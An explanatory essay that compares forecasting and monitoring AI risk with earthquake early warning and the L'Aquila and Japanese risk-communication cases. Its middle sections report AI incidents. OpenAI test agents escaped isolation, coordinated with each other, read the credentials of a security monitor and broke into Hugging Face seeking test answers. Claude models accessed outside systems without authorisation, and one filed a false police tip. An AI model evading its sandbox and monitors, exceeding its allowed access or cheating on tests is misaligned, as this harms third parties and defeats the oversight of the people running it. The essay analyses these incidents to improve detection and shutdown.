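Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

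Seven months is a large error for anyone who has to prepare. Someone who extended the trend line would have expected a model this capable around November. A safety buffer like Google's would have been too small if it allowed for only three months of progress at the usual rate. Seven months is also about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cybersecurity, and that lag is most of the notice that defenders get.

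The jump was hard to see at first. The best models were already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks that people used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Some testers had also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder benchmarks and the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results for the April version. The institute has been building harder cyber tests since 2023 to keep up with the models.

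The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at real discoveries. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Greater ability may not explain all of the rise, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was large but the advance in finding them was unclear.

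Forecasts also depend on which trend the forecaster uses. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model does not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, though he says this renewed ability is effectively a break itself. If he is right, extrapolating from past scores failed because it left out model size, and forecasters should track the inputs to a model as well as its scores.

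The seven-month figure is retrospective, since Epoch AI chose its benchmarks and drew its line after the release. For a prospective test, forecasters would have to register their benchmarks, method and probabilities before the next model appears, and someone else would have to score them. They should also include simple baselines, such as "the next model will score the same as the last one". Enough major models come out each year for this test to produce useful results quickly, although any benchmark that saturates during the test would have to be replaced under rules everyone had agreed on beforehand.

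### How capability tests can fail

The tests behind an extrapolated trend limit its accuracy. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled testing mathematically and simulated how testing can fail. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that a test can miss an ability the AI system has but never show one it lacks. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has shown, so it can be too low but not too high.

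The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity, r, which can differ along the scale. In the simplest case, where r is constant, the chance that testers notice a system has passed a threshold is

1 − e^(−r × (true level − threshold))

In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 50 and r is 0.2 per point. The chance of detection is zero when the system's true level reaches 50, 63% at 55, and 86% at 60. The average estimate for a system at 60 is about 55.

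Suppose evaluators have many tests for known dangers but few for worse ones, so that r drops to 0.05 above 50. The chance of noticing that a system at 60 has passed the threshold falls to 39%. The average estimate falls to about 49, so evaluators would typically report that the system was just below the threshold when it was already well past it.

Bova and colleagues describe two failures: biased estimates of how dangerous systems are, and a delay in detecting that a system has crossed a threshold. They attribute both to uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. Uncertainty makes it hard to know which tests to build, and competition can leave too few resources for testing or stop companies from acting on sound results. They recommend splitting funding between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers that may still be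 some way off.

The simulation cannot show how large the bias is in practice, because nobody has measured r for real evaluations. The assumption that test results are never too high is also doubtful, since leaked answers can inflate the estimate. But the saturated benchmarks of April 2026 are a good example of the problem, since few tests were left at the top of the scale when a much stronger model arrived.

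### Event trees for AI harm

Knowing what a model can do is only the first step in estimating the probability of harm. An event tree can link the model's capabilities to that probability. The next example, again with invented numbers, is of a criminal group using an open-weight model to cause more than a billion dollars of damage within a year.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
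| An open-weight model is capable of such an attack | 0.5 |
| A competent group tries it | 0.4 |
| The attack succeeds before defenders fix the flaw | 0.1 |
| The damage exceeds a billion dollars | 0.2 |

The product is 0.004, or 0.4%. If evaluators then prove that an open-weight model has the ability, the first step rises from 0.5 to 1 and the product doubles to 0.8%. But most of the uncertainty is in the other three steps, which capability evaluations barely address. The second step depends on what criminals want and expect, which published evaluation results may change. Exercises against realistic copies of company networks could inform the third step, and insurers' records of past attacks could inform the fourth.

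People have also used event trees for more speculative dangers. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps, gave each a conditional probability, and estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The tree is valuable because critics can say which step they reject. But most of Carlsmith's steps rest on argument, whereas a volcanologist can compare at least some steps with records from other volcanoes. Nothing that happened between Carlsmith's two estimates could have shown which was more accurate.

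Weighting experts by their record would be harder in AI than in volcanology. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks forecasts that have come due, which organisers would need to test experts' calibration. Existing survey forecasts are unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date by which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, a different but closely related question, was 69 years later, in 2116. Organisers could start building a record by asking AI experts to forecast benchmark scores, incidents and releases over the next six months, then weighting the experts by their accuracy.

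### Forecasting an ability and forecasting a catastrophe

Capability forecasts and catastrophe forecasts need separate records. Forecasters can make dozens of capability forecasts a year and learn from their mistakes, but they may never learn much from their forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. Their estimates imply an 82% and a 36% chance, respectively, of twenty years without a disaster. If those twenty years pass without one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 2.3 to 1, even though their annual estimates differ by a factor of five.

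Seismologists get around this problem by counting small earthquakes. Someone could try the same with AI incidents, but there is no established counterpart of the Gutenberg-Richter law. In a hypothetical year, 1,000 AI-assisted attacks each cost at least $1 million. If the number falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in cost, the equivalent of b = 1, one attack a year should cost at least $1 billion. If the equivalent of b were 1.3, there would be one about every eight years, and if it were 0.7, about eight every year. Researchers would have to measure how fast the number falls from a consistent list of incidents, including the small ones that companies now have little reason to report.

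They would also need a reason to think the slope continues for larger events. Large and small earthquakes come from the same process, a fault slipping over a larger or smaller area. Large and small frauds may also share a process, as may many cyberattacks. But an AI system escaping human control might have nothing in common with everyday incidents, in which case its probability couldn't be estimated from them, however many were recorded.

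An AI observatory could still publish forecasts of the earlier steps and let outsiders check their accuracy. It could forecast, for example, when an open-weight model will match a given benchmark score, or how many serious break-ins will involve AI agents next quarter. It should also publish its estimate for the catastrophe and the event tree behind it, since officials will otherwise make up their own. But it should label that estimate as a judgement, because a good record of forecasting benchmark scores would be only weak evidence that the last steps of the tree were right.

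## Warnings sent after an event has begun

Seismologists have no precursor they can use to predict an earthquake, but they can detect one within seconds of its start. Earthquake early warning systems send alerts in the time between that detection and the arrival of strong shaking. Some harm from AI systems may also start where people can see it and take time to spread.

### How an alert outruns the shaking

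An earthquake produces fast, mild P waves and slower, damaging S waves. Near the surface, P waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and S waves at about 3.5. An electronic message covers the same distances almost instantly.

1. The P wave reaches the nearest seismometers, which send their readings to a processing centre.
2. Software estimates where the earthquake began from the times at which the wave reached different instruments, and its magnitude from how much the ground moved.
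3. From the location and magnitude, the software predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each district.
4. If the prediction passes a threshold, the system alerts phones, broadcasters and railways.
5. The software repeats the calculation as more readings arrive.

Japan measures shaking at a given place on an intensity scale from 0 to 7. The public alert goes out when the predicted intensity is "lower 5" or above, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

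The Japan Meteorological Agency publishes how long each alert took. For a magnitude 5.8 earthquake off eastern Hokkaido in October 2025, it was 4.3 seconds from first detection, according to the agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況*. Suppose another earthquake takes just as long to process, the nearest seismometer is 20 kilometres from the source, and delivery to phones takes one second. A town 100 kilometres from the source would then get about 20 seconds:

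| Step | Seconds after the earthquake starts |
|---|---|
| P wave reaches the seismometer (20 ÷ 6) | 3.3 |
| Agency issues the alert (+ 4.3) | 7.6 |
| Phones sound (+ 1) | 8.6 |
| S waves reach the town (100 ÷ 3.5) | 28.6 |

At 30 kilometres the S waves also take 8.6 seconds, so the alert and the shaking arrive together. Anyone closer gets no warning. The radius of this "blind zone" is the speed of the S waves multiplied by the total delay. Moving the seismometer to within 10 kilometres would save 1.7 seconds and shrink the radius by about 6 kilometres, but no network can eliminate the zone, because the P wave needs time to reach an instrument. The shaking is usually strongest inside the blind zone. The alerts are most useful in large earthquakes, which can do damage far outside it.

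### Speed against accuracy

Every second the software spends checking its estimate adds 3.5 kilometres to the blind zone's radius. In an earthquake off Japan's Sanriku coast on April 20, 2026, the public warning came 19.8 seconds after the first detection, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*. With that delay, the town in the example would get about 4 seconds of warning instead of 20, and the blind zone's radius would be 84 kilometres.

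But an alert based on very little data can be badly wrong. In August 2016, noise at one seismometer produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The forecast was meant only for specialist providers, but it reached people through smartphone apps, and the agency cancelled it 15 seconds later. In January 2018, according to The Japan Times (2018), the software treated two small earthquakes in different parts of the country as one of magnitude 6.4, and people around Tokyo received phone alerts to prepare for strong shaking that never came. Early readings may also make a great earthquake look too small, because the fault can take a minute or more to finish breaking.

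The agency's answer is to publish early, revise often and keep most of its estimates away from the general public. In October 2025 it issued 42 forecasts, mainly of use to specialist users, and only one public warning. The forecasts can swing a lot. During a magnitude 4.6 earthquake on August 18, 2025, the estimate briefly rose to 6.4, as the agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) explains. Readings at two seafloor stations had gone outside their permitted range, so the software held the last acceleration value constant for several seconds. It calculates magnitude from displacement, which it gets by integrating acceleration twice. A constant false acceleration *a* adds a displacement of

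½ × a × t²

so the error quadruples each time the duration *t* doubles. The highest predicted intensity was 4, one step below the threshold for a public warning. The agency corrected the permitted range and stopped using the two stations for a week.

### The false alert of October 16, 2026

At about 12:38 p.m. on October 16, 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, 160 kilometres underground. Two minutes later, Japan's system issued a warning for a region from Hokkaido to central Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026) says that the software had placed the earthquake in the Kuril Islands, northeast of Hokkaido, and estimated its magnitude at 9.9. An earthquake that size would release about 30,000 times as much energy as the real one. The alert predicted shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but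 the strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1.

The alert sounded on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). A railway protection system cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, and trains did not resume there until 12:55. The agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes. Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reports that the agency had never before retracted a public earthquake warning. Some phones announced the cancellation with the same chime as the alarm.

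The agency gave a fuller explanation that afternoon, described in TECH+'s *気象庁、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026). The software had applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in Japan to a very distant one. It had also used different locations for the earthquake when calculating its magnitude and the shaking. The agency had repaired both faults by November 17, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect had allowed the mismatched locations, and a human error during a system update had removed a safeguard that should have kept distant earthquakes out of the magnitude calculation.

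More seismometers would not have fixed either fault. A plausibility check might have helped, since instruments have never recorded an earthquake above magnitude 9.5. But it would have missed a false magnitude of 8.5, and the agency would still have to decide what the software should do with a magnitude that failed the check during a real earthquake.

The software had already made an error in June, when waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines led it to report a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan, where nobody had felt anything. The agency promised in its *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026) to look into better ways of identifying distant earthquakes. The two errors may have had different causes, but both occurred when software was handling an earthquake far outside the area it was built for.

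The false alert also exposed a fault that could have led to deaths in a real earthquake. The mobile carrier NTT Docomo did not deliver the warning through its alert service, and it finished repairing the system the next evening, according to ケータイ Watch's *ドコモ、16日地震の「緊急地震速報」不配の原因を解消* (2026).

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 unfolded over days, so a warning sent after it began could easily have arrived in time. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents that were supposed to work separately, with no internet access, found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

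| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and revoke their access |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
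| July 8 | Agents get back online |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise the intruders as its own agents. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's instruments had detected something two weeks before the break-in, and staff had linked it to the right test, but they had no rule for what to do next. In Japan, an alert goes out automatically when the predicted shaking reaches lower 5 on the country's seismic intensity scale. At OpenAI, the staff on call had to decide, and the managers who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the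 messages between agents.

These signals look clearer in hindsight, as OpenAI acknowledges. Outsiders cannot judge how bad the June decision was without knowing how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed. But a much simpler rule, to stop the test if an agent that should be offline reaches the internet, would have been enough.

OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so that the test would show what the models could do. OpenAI concluded in its report that the product safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which is plausible, although it reached this conclusion knowing what had happened. A company can let a model attempt an attack inside a test and still monitor whether it gets out of the test, but the monitor needs protection too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the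 agents read credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency calls for AI companies and government officials to meet every week to piece together weak signals like these. Such a council might have recognised the pattern in May and June. It would have been far too slow for the break-in itself, in which the agents took more than 17,000 actions over three days, or about four a minute.

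### Incidents found in old records

OpenAI had an alarm that eventually went off, whereas Anthropic found three break-ins by searching old records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and announced on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. It also gave METR, an evaluation nonprofit, access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so METR may find incidents that Anthropic missed.

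An alarm for unexpected internet access could have caught the misconfiguration early. It would not have helped in another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A monitor would have had to judge each action to catch this, which is much harder than detecting a connection that should not exist.

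Small incidents can stay hidden for longer. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the case took two months to come to light, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response to this and similar cases, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

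### Reporting deadlines

California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). For comparison:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First detection to public alert, Hokkaido earthquake of October 2025 | 4.3 seconds |
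| False earthquake alert to its cancellation | 8 minutes |
| New York reporting deadline | 72 hours |
| First Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's recognition of its agents | 9 days |
| California reporting deadline | 15 days |
| False police tip to its detection and reporting | About 2 months |

The legal deadlines can't be compared directly with the delays, because they start when a developer learns of an incident rather than when it happens. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, well within both limits. If the deadlines had started with the break-in, OpenAI would have met California's and missed New York's by seven days. A company that monitors its systems badly can therefore obey either law and still report an incident months after it happened. The false police tip probably would not count as a critical safety incident, since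 the laws mainly cover death, injury and catastrophic risk.

The deadlines are still useful because they let officials count incidents and give other companies a chance to check for the same problem. A regulator could also require companies to report the date each incident began, which would show how long each company takes to notice.

### What automatic shutdown could do

For an AI system, the time to spare is

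(time from first detectable sign to harm) − (time to detect, decide and shut down)

The Hugging Face agents got back online on July 8 and broke in on July 11, so the first term was about three days. A program that cut them off within ten minutes would have acted almost three days before the break-in. OpenAI's alarm came on July 19, eleven days after the agents got back online and eight days after the break-in.

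Automatic shutdown has a big advantage over an earthquake alert, which can only help people protect themselves. A company can switch off its own agents, so even a late shutdown limits the damage. If OpenAI had stopped its agents on July 12, Hugging Face would already have been a victim, but the agents would have had less time inside its systems.

False alarms limit where companies can use automatic shutdown. Suppose a monitor had caught all three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs but wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand. It would have stopped about 141 harmless runs, and only about 2% of its alarms would have been right. That is acceptable in a test, because engineers can repeat the run. On a public service that handles 100 million tasks a day, the same error rate would interrupt about 100,000 harmless tasks daily. The shutdown itself also has to be safe. A stopped train is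 usually safer than a moving one in an earthquake, but cutting off an AI system that helps run a hospital could hurt patients.

Some harm has no gap between the first sign and the damage. The false police tip took a single form submission, and the police would have received it before a monitor detected it. An agent can delete a database or publish stolen records just as fast. Such actions need approval before they take effect, which slows the agent down. A company cannot take back a chatbot's answer about making a biological weapon, but the user still needs weeks or months to act on it, so an immediate alert to the police could prevent an attack.

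Other harm has no clear beginning to detect. If thousands of people use AI to make frauds slightly more persuasive, each conversation may look ordinary, and the damage shows up only in crime statistics months later.

A developer also cannot shut down an open-weight model running on someone else's computers, or a stolen copy of a closed model. Potential victims would have to rely on warnings from one another. The first company attacked is in the blind zone and gets no warning, but it can send details of the attack to the others, much as the seismometer nearest an earthquake gives distant towns time to prepare. Hugging Face made its public disclosure five days after the first break-in. If the next group of agents attacks many companies within hours, a warning that takes five days will come too late for all of them.

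## Telling the public about a small chance of disaster

Premise 4 of the argument for an AI observatory is that people respond sensibly when they hear the chance of harm, but they have to understand it first. An earthquake alert on a phone needs little explanation, because the shaking is seconds away and people only need to get under a table. A 1% chance of disaster within a week is much harder to explain. In 2009 an Italian official described a small chance of an earthquake as no chance, and people in the city of L'Aquila believed him. Japan has since tried the opposite policy, telling everyone about the small chance.

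### The week before the L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes began shaking the area around L'Aquila, in the mountains of central Italy, in October 2008. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) draws on more than 1,100 pages of court documents to reconstruct the events that followed. Over 100 tremors struck in March 2009 alone. Buildings cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution. Experts had known for at least twenty years that many of the city's buildings were weak, but local people told Imperiale and Vanclay that the city had no emergency plan.

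Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, was meanwhile predicting earthquakes from radon levels. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, counts at least two false alarms among his predictions. Government scientists replied that nobody could predict earthquakes, that swarms like this were common in the region, and that the chance of a large earthquake remained small. They were correct, but people stayed worried. On 29 March Giuliani told the authorities that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near the town of Sulmona. He was wrong about both the time and the place, according to *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014). Anyone who had moved from Sulmona to L'Aquila on his advice would have moved closer to the earthquake.

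The next day the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and an earthquake of about magnitude 4 followed that afternoon. In a phone call that investigators recorded, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, told a regional councillor that her staff must never say such things. He said he was sending the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila, mainly for the media, to "reassure and calm people". He told her they would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors are better than silence, because the tremors release energy and prevent a major earthquake.

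Small earthquakes do not release enough energy to prevent a large one. Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. Small earthquakes also make a large one more likely for a while.

The experts met for one hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist in the chair, added that a large earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. Nobody asked the regional civil protection official what preparations he had made.

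Most people heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, who was not a seismologist. He said in a television interview that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were discharging energy, and he recommended a glass of the local red wine. The appeal court found that he gave the interview before the meeting, although some accounts place it afterwards. At least two television stations and a newspaper reported his words the next morning as the scientists' own conclusion, according to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017).

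People in the area traditionally slept outdoors after a strong tremor. Late on 5 April a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city, and Vincenzo Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to take their frightened nine-year-old daughter outside. Vittorini remembered hearing that each shock made a big one less likely, and he persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building. His wife and daughter were among the 309 people the earthquake killed.

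### What the court punished

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term, according to The Local. Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions a year later, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

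Many scientists abroad thought Italy was punishing the seven for failing to predict an earthquake, and commentators compared the case to Galileo's trial. About 5,000 American scientists signed a petition against the charges. The head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science wrote to Italy's president that the charges appeared to be based on a failure to alert the population.

Billi's judgment, almost 1,000 pages long, doesn't support that reading. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* explains that Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. He objected that nobody could have ruled it out either, and that the defendants had assessed the danger carelessly and left people certain they were safe. He also examined how each victim had behaved in earlier tremors, whether they had heard the meeting's conclusions, and what they did afterwards.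 He left out people who would have died anyway, such as an elderly woman who always slept near her door because she could not spend a night outside.

Vittorini, who led the campaign for a trial, saw it the same way. Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict* quotes him as saying, "All we wanted was clearer information on risks in order to make our choices".

False reassurance is clearly the better account of what the trial was about, but that doesn't mean the six scientists were guilty of it. Amato, Cocco and colleagues, who worked at the same national institute as two of the defendants, argue in *The L'Aquila trial* (2013) that no seismologist at the meeting had ruled out a strong earthquake, and that the law makes civil protection authorities responsible for managing risk. The appeal judges accepted that official reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, but they blamed only De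 Bernardinis. Lucy Jones, who helped develop the USGS aftershock formula, told Physics World that this seemed "an appropriate criminal outcome".

The appeal judges were less convincing on seismology. They found no reason to think the swarm had increased the danger, and said scientists had taken the idea seriously only since L'Aquila. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna, called this false in Cartlidge (2015), *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*. He thinks a swarm is an important warning sign even though 99 out of 100 don't lead to a major earthquake.

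Jordan, who chaired the international forecasting commission that Italy set up afterwards, thinks the authorities made their mistake by accepting a yes-or-no question. Giuliani's predictions had people asking whether a larger earthquake would come. Officials could not say yes, and their attempts to calm people sounded like no. Jordan calls this an "anti-alarm". The swarm had raised the probability perhaps a hundredfold, and it was still below 1%. They could have said both things, along with some advice:

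- A damaging earthquake is much more likely this week than usual, but the chance is still less than 1 in 100.
- If your building is old or cracked and you can sleep somewhere safer, consider doing so.
- If you usually go outside after a strong tremor, keep doing it.

Nobody can know how many lives this would have saved, and many people would have stayed in bed. But it would have required very little effort, and it would not have led Vittorini to give up a sensible habit.

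The advice about old buildings matters because the experts discussed the hazard but said little about the risk. Billi thought they should have considered the state of the housing. The appeal court thought this was irrelevant because everyone at the meeting already knew what state the housing was in. That may be legally correct, but the families deciding where to sleep were not at the meeting.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

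Two days before Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck nearby, and nobody warned that a larger one might follow. Researchers later listed other cases worldwide in which an earthquake of about magnitude 7 was followed within a week by one of magnitude 8 or more. According to Shinya Yasumoto of the University of Tokyo, this research led to two types of public advisory, one for the Nankai Trough off southern Japan and one for the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north. Japan has issued three advisories so far.

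| Advisory | Earthquake that triggered it | Stated chance of a much larger one within about a week | Municipalities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai Trough, August 2024 | Magnitude 7.1 | One in several hundred | 707 |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku, December 2025 | Magnitude 7.5 | About 1% | 182 |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku, April 2026 | Magnitude 7.7 | About 1% | 182 |

No megaquake followed any of them.

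Japan's first megaquake advisory went badly. Shoppers emptied supermarket shelves of rice, noodles and bottled water, even in Tokyo, which was outside the area at risk. Hotels in the hot-spring city of Matsuyama received hundreds of cancellations, towns closed beaches at the height of the holiday season, and the prime minister called off a trip to Central Asia. The Associated Press found that the technical language baffled people. Experts had asked the public to prepare while living normally, but one man in his sixties said he did not know how to do both.

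Officials had also put the chance of a huge Nankai earthquake at 70 to 80% within thirty years and at one in several hundred for the coming week, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. The thirty-year figure is more frightening, but it was just as true a month earlier. Spread evenly over thirty years, it comes to about 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary week. The week of the advisory was therefore only a few times more dangerous than an ordinary one, which hardly justifies emptying the shops in Tokyo. Shoppers would have had to calculate the ordinary weekly chance themselves to see this.

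In December 2025 officials were much more specific. AP (2025) reports that they stressed the advisory was not a prediction, gave the figure of about 1%, and asked people to carry on with work and daily life. They also advised people, for that week, to keep an emergency bag, shoes and a helmet ready, agree with family how to evacuate, and sleep in day clothes instead of pyjamas. The advice suits the probability, because sleeping in day clothes for a week is little trouble and could save several minutes if a tsunami is coming.

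Officials gave much the same message in April 2026, as Scripps News' *Japan issues mega-quake advisory following powerful 7.5 earthquake* shows. (The magnitude in the title is a preliminary one.)

### What people understood and did

Miyagi Prefecture, on the Sanriku coast, surveyed 8,892 users of an official local app in January 2026. Before the December advisory, 56.7% had known the advisory's name and 26.8% had understood its content. Afterwards, 83.1% knew the name and 48.5% understood the content. Many people learned what the advisory was when a real one was issued, but more than half still did not understand it, even among people willing to answer a disaster survey.

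Rikuzentakata, a coastal city devastated by the 2011 tsunami, surveyed its residents after each of the two northern advisories. For the second survey, in June 2026, the city chose 1,000 adults using quotas to match the population's ages, and 47.2% replied by post or online. The local newspaper Tokai Shimpo published the results in 菅野 (2026), *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
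|---|---|
| Already knew the advisory's name | 58% |
| Understood its meaning well or a little | 92% |
| Checked emergency supplies | 34% |
| Checked evacuation sites and routes | 30% |
| Stayed ready to flee at once | 25% |
| Took no particular action | 31% |
| Think the advisory is still needed | 90% |

Awareness had risen by 18.5 percentage points since the first survey. Although 83% of respondents thought the city should open a voluntary shelter during an advisory, only six people from five households slept in the one it opened in April.

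These results are encouraging, but 528 of the 1,000 people did not reply. The true share who took no action in April could be anywhere from about 15%, if all the nonrespondents did something, to about 67%, if none did. The upper figure is probably too high, but people who ignore advisories may well ignore surveys about them too. Respondents may also have misremembered what they did, since they were answering about two months later. On June 25, during the survey, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off the same prefecture and may have made some respondents more favorable toward advisories.

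The 92% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people rated their own understanding. A better question would have been "Out of 100 advisories like this one, how many would you expect to be followed by a magnitude 8 earthquake?" Someone who answers 50 has misunderstood the advisory, even if they rated their understanding highly.

People who do nothing after an advisory may still have understood it. After the December advisory, the city of Iwaki ran an open web survey and attributed more than 70% of the inaction it found to "normalcy bias", the tendency to assume that everything will go on as usual. But some of those people may have lived on high ground, and others may have kept an emergency bag packed since 2011.

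Yoshio Nakamura, who heads Rikuzentakata's disaster bureau, worries about how people will respond as advisories pass without an earthquake. He told the newspaper that people will get used to them, and he is watching whether they make a habit of checking their supplies each time or of assuming that it's fine to do nothing.

He has good reason to worry. If each advisory carries a 1% chance, it will take 69 advisories before the odds that a megaquake has followed at least one of them pass 50%. At one advisory a year, most residents would never see one followed by a megaquake. Telling people that 99 out of 100 advisories will come to nothing should help, since a quiet week is then what officials told them to expect. Japan will find out over the next decade or two whether it keeps people packing their bags after the tenth quiet week.

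The June 25 earthquake shook part of the coast at upper 6, the second-highest step on Japan's intensity scale, but there was no advisory. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震に伴う北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に係る調査結果について* (2026) explains that the earthquake's moment magnitude, a more careful measure of size, was 6.8, below the threshold of 7.0. A larger earthquake can still follow one of magnitude 6.8. But once people expect an advisory after every strong earthquake, they can easily take its absence as an all-clear, much as people in L'Aquila took the officials' attempts to calm them.

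### Rules for announcing a small probability

The first rule is to publish probabilities at regular intervals, in quiet periods as well as in a crisis. Jordan's commission recommended this for earthquakes, and also recommended never introducing a new kind of information during a crisis. People who have seen a weekly figure of 1 in 10,000 for years have something to compare 1 in 100 with. The Japanese experience supports this, since so many people learned about the advisory only when it arrived. Regular publication also leaves less of an information gap for predictions like Giuliani's to fill.

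Officials should never reassure people more than the evidence justifies. "We cannot predict earthquakes" describes what seismologists are able to do, but a frightened listener easily hears it as "there will be no earthquake". Barberi's conclusion that small tremors were no sure sign of a strong earthquake was true, but it was just as easy to mistake for reassurance. If the probability of a disaster has gone up, officials have to say so, even when it is still small.

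How to phrase the number is less settled. *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) reviews experiments in which people reason better with counts, such as 13 people in 1,000, than with percentages. This advantage may disappear for rare disasters. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight but ignore those below some personal cutoff. When the chance is below that cutoff, saying that a disaster is "a hundred times more likely than usual" may get people to act because it hides how small the chance still is.

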